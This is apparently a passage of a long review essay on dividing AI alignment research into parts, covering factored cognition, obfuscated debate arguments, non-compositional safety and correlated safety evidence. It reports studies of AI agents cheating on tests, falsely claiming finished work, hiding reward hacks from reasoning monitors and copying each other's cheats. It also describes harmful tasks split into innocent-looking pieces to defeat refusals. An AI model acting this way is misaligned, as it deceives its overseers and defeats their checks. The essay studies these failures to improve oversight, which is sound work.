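| Monitor | Yes, one score per answer | Partly, since people must know which test answers are misleading | Yes in testing, but in use a missed answer may go unnoticed |
| Training data or method | No, it can change any behaviour | Partly, through benchmarks and AI auditors | Yes on small models, perhaps not on a very capable one |

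Among alignment subproblems, a lemma is the most like a chip layout. A training method is more like a drug, because it can affect everything the model does. The AI-designed methods that reduced deception and jailbreaks also made the models worse at following instructions. Researchers can look for such side effects in small models first, as drug developers do in animals, but the results may not carry over to much more capable models, just as the results in monkeys did not carry over to the volunteers.

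Alignment is also harder to test than protein design, because a language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, while a protein binds the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A very capable misaligned AI might also harm people who never agreed to try it, whereas a bad reaction in a drug trial harms only the volunteers.

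## Can alignment problems be divided well?

Chip designers inherited the boundary between a circuit and its layout, which their industry had used for decades. Alignment researchers have inherited few such boundaries. Some have hoped for a general way to break almost any hard question into small ones that other people can answer without knowing what the answers are for.

### Small questions without the big picture

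Much of this hope comes from Paul Christiano's iterated amplification. It starts with a weak worker that people trust, such as a person with ten minutes to think, or a model that imitates one. Given a hard question, the worker divides it, passes the parts to copies of itself, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to give the group's answer directly, and this model becomes the worker in the next round. If each worker passes on five subquestions and there are four levels below the top, 781 workers thinking for ten minutes each contribute 130 hours of thought.

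For dividing a problem to be useful, the group working on it must stay as trustworthy as its members. It must also be about as capable as AI built in other ways, or developers will build the other kind. The research organisation Ought studied capability under the name "factored cognition". Its *Progress update* (2018) describes dividing a difficult question into small pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture". For instance, someone should be able to understand a piece of a physics problem without having seen the whole problem or knowing that it is about physics.

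If most questions divide this way, delegation becomes much easier. A team could check one small answer at a time, and an AI that saw only one piece would have little chance to steer the whole design.

### Programming in relay

In autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor before handing over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the players started 40 puzzles and solved four. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

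The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was often not self-contained, because it required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

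The players were new to the format and few worked on each puzzle, so a practised team might do much better. Each player could also see the whole puzzle, so the experiment tested handovers more than division into independent parts.

Claude's agents later formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in separately checked pieces, an approach closer to factored cognition. The checks kept errors like the one in the 41-player chain from passing unnoticed from one agent to the next.

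### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) also tested whether people could evaluate an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and supporting quotations. Another expert added quotations against it.

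The judges hadn't read the review, and each judgement covered a single step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The experiment covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the system accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. But this result uses the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. With another reasonable method, the system accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones.

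In eight of those nine mistakes, judges failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short rebuttal. The judges' answers were reasonable given the pieces they saw, none of which contained the information they needed.

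Ought hoped to do better with larger trees that made each step simpler. Larger trees also need more reliable judges, because wrongly rejecting one step means rejecting the whole argument. If judges independently pass each sound step 90% of the time, they accept a sound argument with four steps 66% of the time, but one with 20 steps only 12% of the time.

These experiments show that people can lose the relevant information even when they divide a question about a one-page film review. They don't refute factored cognition, though. As its defenders point out, a few dozen people with short trees of subquestions were never likely to solve very hard problems, and the real scheme would use far more workers, many of them AI.

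### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Division is riskier when whoever divides the question wants a particular answer. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often divide a false argument so that both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither could find the faulty step. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and the earlier example of the huge number and its hidden factors is a simple illustration of it.

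The debaters' method works for many kinds of question:

1. Start with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue for the subclaim, and repeat.

If the original answer is wrong, the debater soon has many plausible assumptions, some of them false, and nobody knows which. Checking a few at random rarely helps. If one of 500 assumptions is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 4% chance of finding it.

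Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. In their examples of honest arguments, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a small point to decide in favour of the honest side. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, reduces the problem for arguments that still hold despite small errors.

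Many important decisions may have no argument that meets this standard. Experts are often right to be 90% sure of something they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up through experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar difficulty with AI, where a computation may be short in a form that an AI can judge but too long for the AI to write out in a form that people can judge.

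An AI could produce obfuscated arguments without intending to deceive anyone, since producing them doesn't require knowing whether the answer is true. Training that rewards convincing arguments might be enough to cause this. A team avoids this danger if it divides the problem itself and delegates only the parts, but then it has to find a good division.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who worked on the natural latents lemma, thinks that finding the division is usually the hard part. He accepts that good divisions exist, such as those that production lines and competitive markets depend on, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. But people discovered these divisions for particular problems, and nobody has a general method for finding them. A plan to keep dividing alignment into smaller subproblems needs a good division at every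 level, and a single subproblem that people can't divide may ruin it.

It is better to divide an alignment problem into subproblems that each involve only a few components of the system. Suppose a team divides "build a trustworthy assistant" into making it honest, making it useful and making it refuse harmful requests. Together these might cover everything the team wants, but all three depend on the same training, so work on one can undo work on another.

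Wentworth also expects large trees of workers to have the problems of large organisations. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question it was given and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, others will pass it up the tree, whether or not it is true. Critics reply that organisations suffer mainly from conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answers that he saw plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing.

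Wentworth's objection to outsourcing alignment research is about the person who asks for the work. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client wants seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. An expert explains at length why this is impossible, but the client concludes that it must be possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who outsource alignment to be in the client's position, unable to tell a sensible request from an incoherent one or a real expert from a confident fraud.

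He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal. A colleague inspects the model and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that it isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. But the answer has nothing to do with whether the proposal is good. Because nobody notices the mistake, they can't correct it by trial and error.

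Wentworth's example has dated, because current models answer questions far better than the text predictors in this story, but he always expected the real mistakes to be subtler. He advises people to learn more about the hard parts of alignment themselves, since even partial knowledge makes them more likely to notice when something is wrong.

### When paying for results works

People often buy work they couldn't do themselves. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client can benefit from an expert's work. The reviewer adds that if this were generally false, even someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince most of the people who mattered.

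Another reply sets out three conditions under which a non-expert can outsource a project:

- The project is achievable.
- The client can verify success.
- The client can offer a credible reward for the result.

President Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a moon landing and recognised success without knowing how to build a rocket. But if Louis XV had offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, nobody would have had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked.

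Verification can also come too late to be useful. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired a programmer to build a simple app for keeping track of customers. He could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he couldn't afford to keep paying new programmers to build the whole app until one did it well.

Alignment problems vary widely in how well they meet the three conditions. A formally stated lemma meets them if it is provable, and reducing a well-measured failure comes fairly close. A bounty works only if the client can tell real results from fake ones. Anthropic's automated researchers were in effect working for a bounty, since only their scores counted, and some of them cheated.

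A request to make a superintelligent agent safe fails the test. A misaligned agent may look like a success until it is too late to correct, whereas a rocket that misses the moon has obviously failed. People also don't know whether the request, as they would word it, is achievable or is impossible like the request for seven perpendicular lines.

People who hire other people face the same problem, since they are no better at recognising a correct solution when it comes from a human. Wentworth answers that people can gain expertise and so verify a wider range of work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expresses hope that AI can help with this, and proposes first automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate conceptual research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that other fields also have trouble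 evaluating work and will try to solve this, though perhaps too late for alignment.

### An AI that left out the question

People who find it hard to divide a problem might ask an AI to do it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, as part of a study of whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and recruited more than 420 people online. For each of the questions on which it was least confident, the model wrote a list of subtasks, nine on average, and proposed an answer to each subtask. People had to answer the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, which were about one in five. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

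The table compares the accuracy of people working alone with the accuracy after this division:

| Type of question | People alone | After division |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that combine several facts | 45% | 55% |
| Comprehension of long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 18% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Does an assistant have a hidden agenda? | 57% | 0% |
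| Is an agent carrying out sabotage? | 17% | 0% |
| Is an assistant spreading lies? | 100% | 0% |

Division worked best on the searches. To identify a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, people can look up each fact separately. The method beat both people alone and the AI alone, which scored 30%. The improvement on long stories is less impressive because the method only matched the AI's own score, and people answered almost none of the subtasks. The 18% on academic questions is only two correct answers.

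In one of the sabotage cases, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided the case into 14 operational subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered them all with high confidence and sent none to a person. None of the subtasks was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. In another case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini's ten subtasks were about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away.

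Every answer in such a list could be right and still not help anyone detect the deception. The rule for involving people did not help either, because on these three sets the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

These results come from one small model with one set of instructions, and each deception set had at most ten questions in this part of the study. The fall in the science set is probably exaggerated too, because the correct option always came first and people working alone chose the first option more often than chance. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to check at each stage whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. A stronger model with that instruction would probably avoid the gardening mistake. But writing the instruction required someone who knew the purpose of the exercise, and the original failure happened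 because the AI controlled the division.

### A bet on the parts

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes leaving the division to AI permanently. A "planner" model, more capable than people, learns to divide a hard task into subtasks simple enough for a human-level AI to solve and judge. Developers regularly update the human-level AI to reflect people's current values. The planner combines the partial solutions, and an automatic verifier checks whether the result is correct.

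Nobody evaluates whether the complete solution is aligned with human values, because it may be too complicated to judge. The scheme therefore relies on what Mai and colleagues call "part-to-complete generalization", the assumption that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned, the complete solution will be too. They expect this to hold to some extent but say that researchers still need to measure it.

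They illustrate the risk with an AI that has to book a restaurant for a group. Its subtasks are to ask a person for their favourite restaurants, find one that suits everybody, and book a table. An AI that can do all three properly might still book every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits the group. If six people each name three different restaurants, it would make 18 bookings instead of one.

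Mai and colleagues warn against making the subtasks too simple, since this moves the difficult decisions into the step that combines their results. Their draft training procedure may encourage this because it adds up the rewards for all the subtasks. If those rewards are positive, the planner could get more reward by creating many trivial subtasks. Averaging the rewards would remove this incentive, but the planner would still control the combining step, which nobody judges.

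### Which alignment questions divide well

The best divisions come with a rule for combining the answers, and people can check that rule before the work starts. The alignment questions in this table differ greatly in how close they come:

| Question | Best available division | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is this formal statement true? | Smaller lemmas, with a proof checker to confirm that they fit together | Whether it was the right statement |
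| Which training settings work best? | A separate run for each combination | Effects outside the chosen metric |
| How can developers reduce a known failure? | Separate tests of many methods | Side effects on other behaviour |
| Do any of these transcripts break a specific rule? | One transcript at a time | Harm spread over several transcripts |
| Is this agent deceiving its users? | No reliable one | How harmless-looking actions serve a hidden purpose |
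| Is this new system safe enough to use? | A list of evidence, with no agreed rule for combining it | Mistakes that several pieces of evidence share |
| What should researchers measure or prove? | None known | Concerns that nobody has put into words |

Even a good division can fail if people simplify it too much. For example, a full sweep of three training settings with five possible values each takes 125 runs. Testing one setting at a time takes at most 15, but it may miss the best combination if the settings affect each other.

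The safety question is difficult because people don't know how independent the pieces of evidence are. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all five will pass it one time in 100,000. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, all five could pass it as often as one time in ten. Dividing the assessment among five teams makes a shared mistake harder to notice unless someone compares the assumptions behind their work.

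A team can test a division before relying on it. For example, it could plant a covert money transfer in a set of records, give the subtasks to people or AIs who don't know about the transfer, and see whether their combined answer exposes it. Such a test would have revealed the problem with the 14 subtasks with little effort, but it works only for kinds of deception that the team has already thought of.

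## When safe parts do not make a safe whole

Suppose a team has divided a problem well, and the answer to every part has passed its test. If the parts are lemmas that together imply a theorem, the team can safely combine them. A property is compositional if a system must have it whenever all its parts do. Safety usually isn't compositional, so a team can install ten components that are each safe and end up with a dangerous system.

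### Privacy adds up, but fairness may not

Differential privacy, a measure of how little a published statistic reveals about any one person, combines in a predictable way. A randomized procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

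When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. If an office publishes two such statistics, using fresh randomness for each, the factors multiply, so the pair is $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-differentially private. Ten statistics with $\varepsilon=0.1$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of at most 1. The office can therefore set a total privacy budget and let ten teams work without knowing what the others publish.

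Fairness has no such rule. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call a procedure fair if it gives similar chances to people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids with probability 0.8 to show each of them its advertisement. A grocery delivery service bids for Ana with probability 0.7 and for Ben with probability 0.1, which is fair because Ana is much more likely to want groceries delivered. Only one advertisement can be shown, and the grocery service wins if both bid. Ana then sees the job advertisement with probability $0.3\times0.8=0.24$, and Ben sees it with probability $0.9\times0.8=0.72$.

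Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with essentially any two tasks and any rule for choosing between rival bids. Their remedy changes only how the platform combines the two advertisers. The platform picks one at random, and only that advertiser may bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.4, although the space sometimes stays empty. They also show that parts that look unfair can form a fair system, so testing parts separately can wrongly suggest that the whole system is fair or that it is unfair.

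The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of whole systems and that accidents can happen when no component has failed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were known to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's written requirements didn't mention this. The software was supposed to shut down the engines when the sensors detected the ground, and the false signal probably caused it to shut them down about 40 metres up.

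### Harmless agents that are dangerous together

Recent formal work applies the same idea to AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces it to three capabilities: a forbidden one and the two it requires. For example, one agent can read patients' medical records and another can post on a public website. Neither can publish the records alone, but together they can. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera's company has a provisional patent on a related method of checking.

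A program can quickly work out everything a group of agents could do if people give it a complete list of which capabilities combine to produce which others. The hard part is writing that list. Spera found that about 43% of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, but they are too common for people to assume that dangerous combinations will be rare or easy to spot.

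Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe as a group, and they prove a limit on testing even a single agent. Suppose an agent's memory holds $L$ entries, each with $B+1$ possible values. They construct an agent that goes through

$$(B+1)^L+L-1$$

different states of memory before it repeats itself, and that could do something dangerous in any one of them. A tester who can only observe what the agent does has to check them all. With 30 entries and two possible values, there are over a billion. This is a worst case, and ordinary agents may be much easier to test, but it means that no method of testing by observation can be both quick and reliable for every agent.

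Dividing a task can also disable a safeguard that works when the task is given whole. Franco and Gershenson cite experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks. When the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking subtasks and gave them to separate sessions, the refusal rate fell to between 6% and 17%. Showing each AI only a small piece of a design makes it harder for an untrustworthy AI to steer the overall design, but it also prevents a trustworthy AI from noticing that the design is harmful.

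### Convincing research and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment is also made of parts, which are the pieces of evidence about a new model. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each model helps people determine whether its successor is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If the assessment is good enough, developers put the successor to work, and it helps assess the next model.

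The plan could fail because a scheming model sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but then people would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is trying to undermine it:

1. Developers need an assessment that shows a low risk and is calibrated, meaning that the risk it states is realistic.
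2. To produce one, someone has to judge what indirect measurements imply about a model's alignment, and how far different pieces of evidence depend on each other. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both.
3. AI agents that learn from human judgement will make mistakes that people tend not to notice.
4. Because alignment lacks safe feedback, developers may discover these mistakes only after deploying a dangerous model.

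Some mistakes occur within individual pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Many errors like these are fairly easy to catch today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

Other mistakes arise when someone combines pieces of research that are each correct. An AI might write ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and honestly report the uncertainty in each one. Someone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence that the next model isn't scheming will be far too confident.

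Such correlations can arise from shared assumptions and methods, from weights and training data that the agents may share, and from biases that the human reviewers may share. Comparing papers in pairs won't necessarily reveal the problem. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third is placed heads up only when they match, any two of the coins look unrelated, but together they determine the third. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time.

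### Three tests, or one test three times

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people start with a 20% estimate that a model is scheming. They have three tests, each of which a scheming model passes 20% of the time and an honest model passes 95% of the time. The model passes all three. If the tests are independent, the remaining chance that it is scheming is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.2^3}{0.2\times0.2^3+0.8\times0.95^3}\approx0.2\%.$$

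If the tests are fully correlated, a model that passes one will pass them all, so the second and third add nothing:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.2+0.8\times0.95}=5\%.$$

The same three results are therefore consistent with a risk of about 1 in 430 or 1 in 20, depending on something none of them shows.

People will rarely know whether their tests are independent. Suppose they put a 90% chance on the tests being independent and a 10% chance on their being fully correlated. The risk is then about 0.8%, more than three times the figure for independent tests. With ten tests instead of three, it is still about 0.8%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the tests share a flaw, and adding tests that might have the same flaw can't reduce it. A team would learn more from looking for the flaw or devising a test that couldn't share it.

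The error can also accumulate as each model helps to assess the next. If five successive models each carry an independent 5% risk of scheming, the chance that at least one is scheming is about 23%, compared with about 1% if each carries a 0.2% risk. A scheming model might then sabotage the assessment of its successors.

### Why AI-made errors may be harder to spot

Human research has correlated errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the problem to be worse when AI does the work:

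- *Optimization pressure.* Training on human feedback rewards research that looks right to people. The errors that remain are therefore likely to be the ones that people miss.
- *Alien mistakes.* An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer may not think to look for it.
- *Correlated research.* A thousand copies of one model have more in common than a thousand researchers.
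- *Volume.* A larger body of evidence has more possible connections between its parts, and reviewers have less time for each part.
- *Arguments that people can't evaluate.* The best case for a very capable system's safety might depend on concepts that nobody can follow.

These arguments are about what is likely, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how correlated AI research currently is. Alien mistakes could also help. If people and AI make different kinds of mistake, each may catch errors the other would miss, unless training has already taught the AI to produce only errors that people overlook.

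The five reasons are much less worrying for a well-chosen bounded subproblem. How persuasive a proof sounds has no effect on Lean's kernel, which checks the ten-thousandth lemma as rigorously as the first. But someone still has to decide what the lemma implies about a real model, and all five reasons apply to that judgement.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google reports a case in which two sensible safety measures interfered with each other (Dragan and Popa, 2026). One was a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a good score. The other was reading the model's written reasoning, where models often mention a shortcut before they take it. One training run accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning.

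The figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them, then took 126 at the end and mentioned 80. Anyone who relied on its reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46.

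This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. If a team had asked one AI to design the penalty and another to design a monitor that reads the reasoning, both the penalty and the monitor could have passed their separate tests. The monitor would have become less reliable only once the team trained a model with the penalty.

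### Agents that learned to cheat from each other

Copies of the same model can also interact badly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with a faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code specifically to pass the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

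In the team experiments, agents shared a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents might take an accepted cheat as permission, or they might simply learn from it how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Both seem to contribute. Agents cheated more when the record labelled the same cheat as accepted rather than rejected, which suggests permission. But many copied rejected cheats too, which suggests that they found the method useful.

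In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the system still failed because it left the rejected code where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves.

Vaid also planted a single cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

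The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that also seems to have spread among agents outside such experiments, through a message board, but it is unclear how strong the influence was. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

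The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem also built on a shared record of accepted work, which helped them. Their record was safe to share because a proof checker decided what counted as proved. Vaid's system, by contrast, accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including the faulty code. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it also passes hidden tests and honest agents have had a chance to warn the others.

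### Testing the parts together

Joint testing would have exposed both interactions. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see each other's graded work. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 address ten alignment failures together because fixing one can make another worse.

The number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. Twenty components form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups. A team can avoid most of this work by testing only the complete system, but then it has to repeat the tests whenever a component changes, and it may not be able to tell from a bad result which components are responsible.

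A joint test also covers only the situations and effects that someone chose to include. When Vaid gave the networks of 256 agents a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A team that had tested only that problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure. For a very capable system, the most informative joint test is to put it to use, which may not be safe.

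### Contracts between components

Engineers can reduce the need for joint tests by writing down what each component needs from the others. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a contract for an agent that handles refunds. It assumes that another service supplies valid information about how much the agent may refund, and guarantees that the agent will then stay within that limit. If every component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of others, people can reason about the system without examining each component's internals. A contract for the Mars lander's software might have assumed that the sensors signal only on the ground, and anyone who compared this with the sensors' known behaviour would have seen the conflict.

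Contracts can also cover large systems in stages. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), engineers combine the guarantees of two modules, check the result, and then treat the pair as a single module in a larger system. If an outside condition changes, such as a payment company's access policy, they can trace which guarantees depended on it.

This works well for conventional software, where each part has a precise specification. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that the methods don't transfer directly to AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and may respond differently each time. A contract for such an agent can usually guarantee proper behavior only with some probability.

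How well those probabilities combine depends on the design. Suppose a task needs ten agents and each breaks its contract 1% of the time. The chance that at least one breaks its contract is at most 10%, however their failures are correlated. But suppose the ten agents are monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If they all miss the same actions, ten monitors are no better than one. Correlated failures are therefore most dangerous where people rely on several safeguards to back each other up, as they do in a safety assessment.

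A system can also cause harm without breaking any contract. In the example based on Spera's result, one agent reads medical records and the other publishes what it receives, both as they should. The contracts would prevent a leak only if someone had thought to forbid that combination. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of guarantees for a training method, because it can affect anything a model does.

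### Leaving the combination to people

A team that keeps the overall design could let AI prove lemmas and run experiments, then decide for itself what the combined results mean. The team could also identify which assumptions would have to be false for each piece of evidence to be misleading, and look for assumptions that recur. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map such dependencies and calculate their effect.

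Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a map of dependencies is enough. It can include only the dependencies that people have noticed, and reviewers with the same training and favourite theories tend to overlook the same ones. Existing methods for dividing hard judgements, such as debate, don't solve this either. They mostly combine answers by simple logic, but an assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that may depend on each other.

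People would find it easier to combine the evidence if there were less of it. They could ask an AI to select the most important papers, but they would be relying on its judgement of what is important. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an AI could periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of work has found. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original work. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. People could examine these few studies carefully. But if the original papers all relied on a mistaken assumption, the new ones could score highly by relying on it too.

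They also propose testing human reviewers directly. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The errors could include mistaken assumptions that several papers share. The test would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review. But as with the planted money transfer, the organizers can hide only the kinds of mistake that they or their AI can think of.

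## How reliance on AI answers weakens human authority

A team that combines the AI's evidence itself must still understand that evidence well enough to disagree with the AI. Otherwise the team keeps only the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish this right, which they call formal authority, from real authority, which is effective control over a decision. Company executives, for example, can overrule the divisions below them, but they often approve whatever the divisions propose because the divisions know more.

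### A model of who really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent to investigate several possible projects. With probability $E$, the principal learns what each project is worth and picks the one that is best for her. If she doesn't, the agent may still have learned this, with probability $e$, and he then recommends the project he likes best. She approves it, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The agent therefore makes the decision in practice with probability

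$$(1-E)\,e.$$

Suppose a team gets ten answers a day from an AI and has time to understand eight, so $E=0.8$. If $e=0.9$, the AI effectively makes 18% of the decisions. If the AI supplies 40 answers a day and the team still understands eight, $E$ falls to 0.2 and the AI's share rises to 72%. At 400 answers a day, its share is 88%, even though the team still signs off on every answer.

The change is easy to miss because the results may stay good. Let $B$ be the value of the principal's favourite project, and $\alpha B$ the average value to her of the agent's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

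$$EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

If $\alpha=0.9$, this falls only from 96% to 85% of $B$ as the AI's share of the decisions rises from 18% to 72%.

A sensible principal will also check less as the agent improves. She gains $(1-\alpha e)B$ by learning about the projects herself, which is 51% of $B$ if $\alpha$ and $e$ are both 0.7, but less than 10% if both are 0.95. Each reduction in checking can be reasonable, provided she knows $\alpha$. But Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that models like this one assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. When a team stops checking, it also no longer collects evidence about $\alpha$.

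Aghion and Tirole see one advantage in an overloaded boss. She is less likely to overrule her agents, so they show more initiative. This advantage probably matters less with an AI, which can search as hard as its instructions and budget allow.

In the model, $E$ depends on how much effort the principal chooses to make. In practice it also depends on her skill, which may decline if she rarely uses it.

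### Does unaided skill decline?

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the examinations that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years.

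AI may not have caused the whole drop. The later patients were slightly younger, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the heavier workload could explain the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

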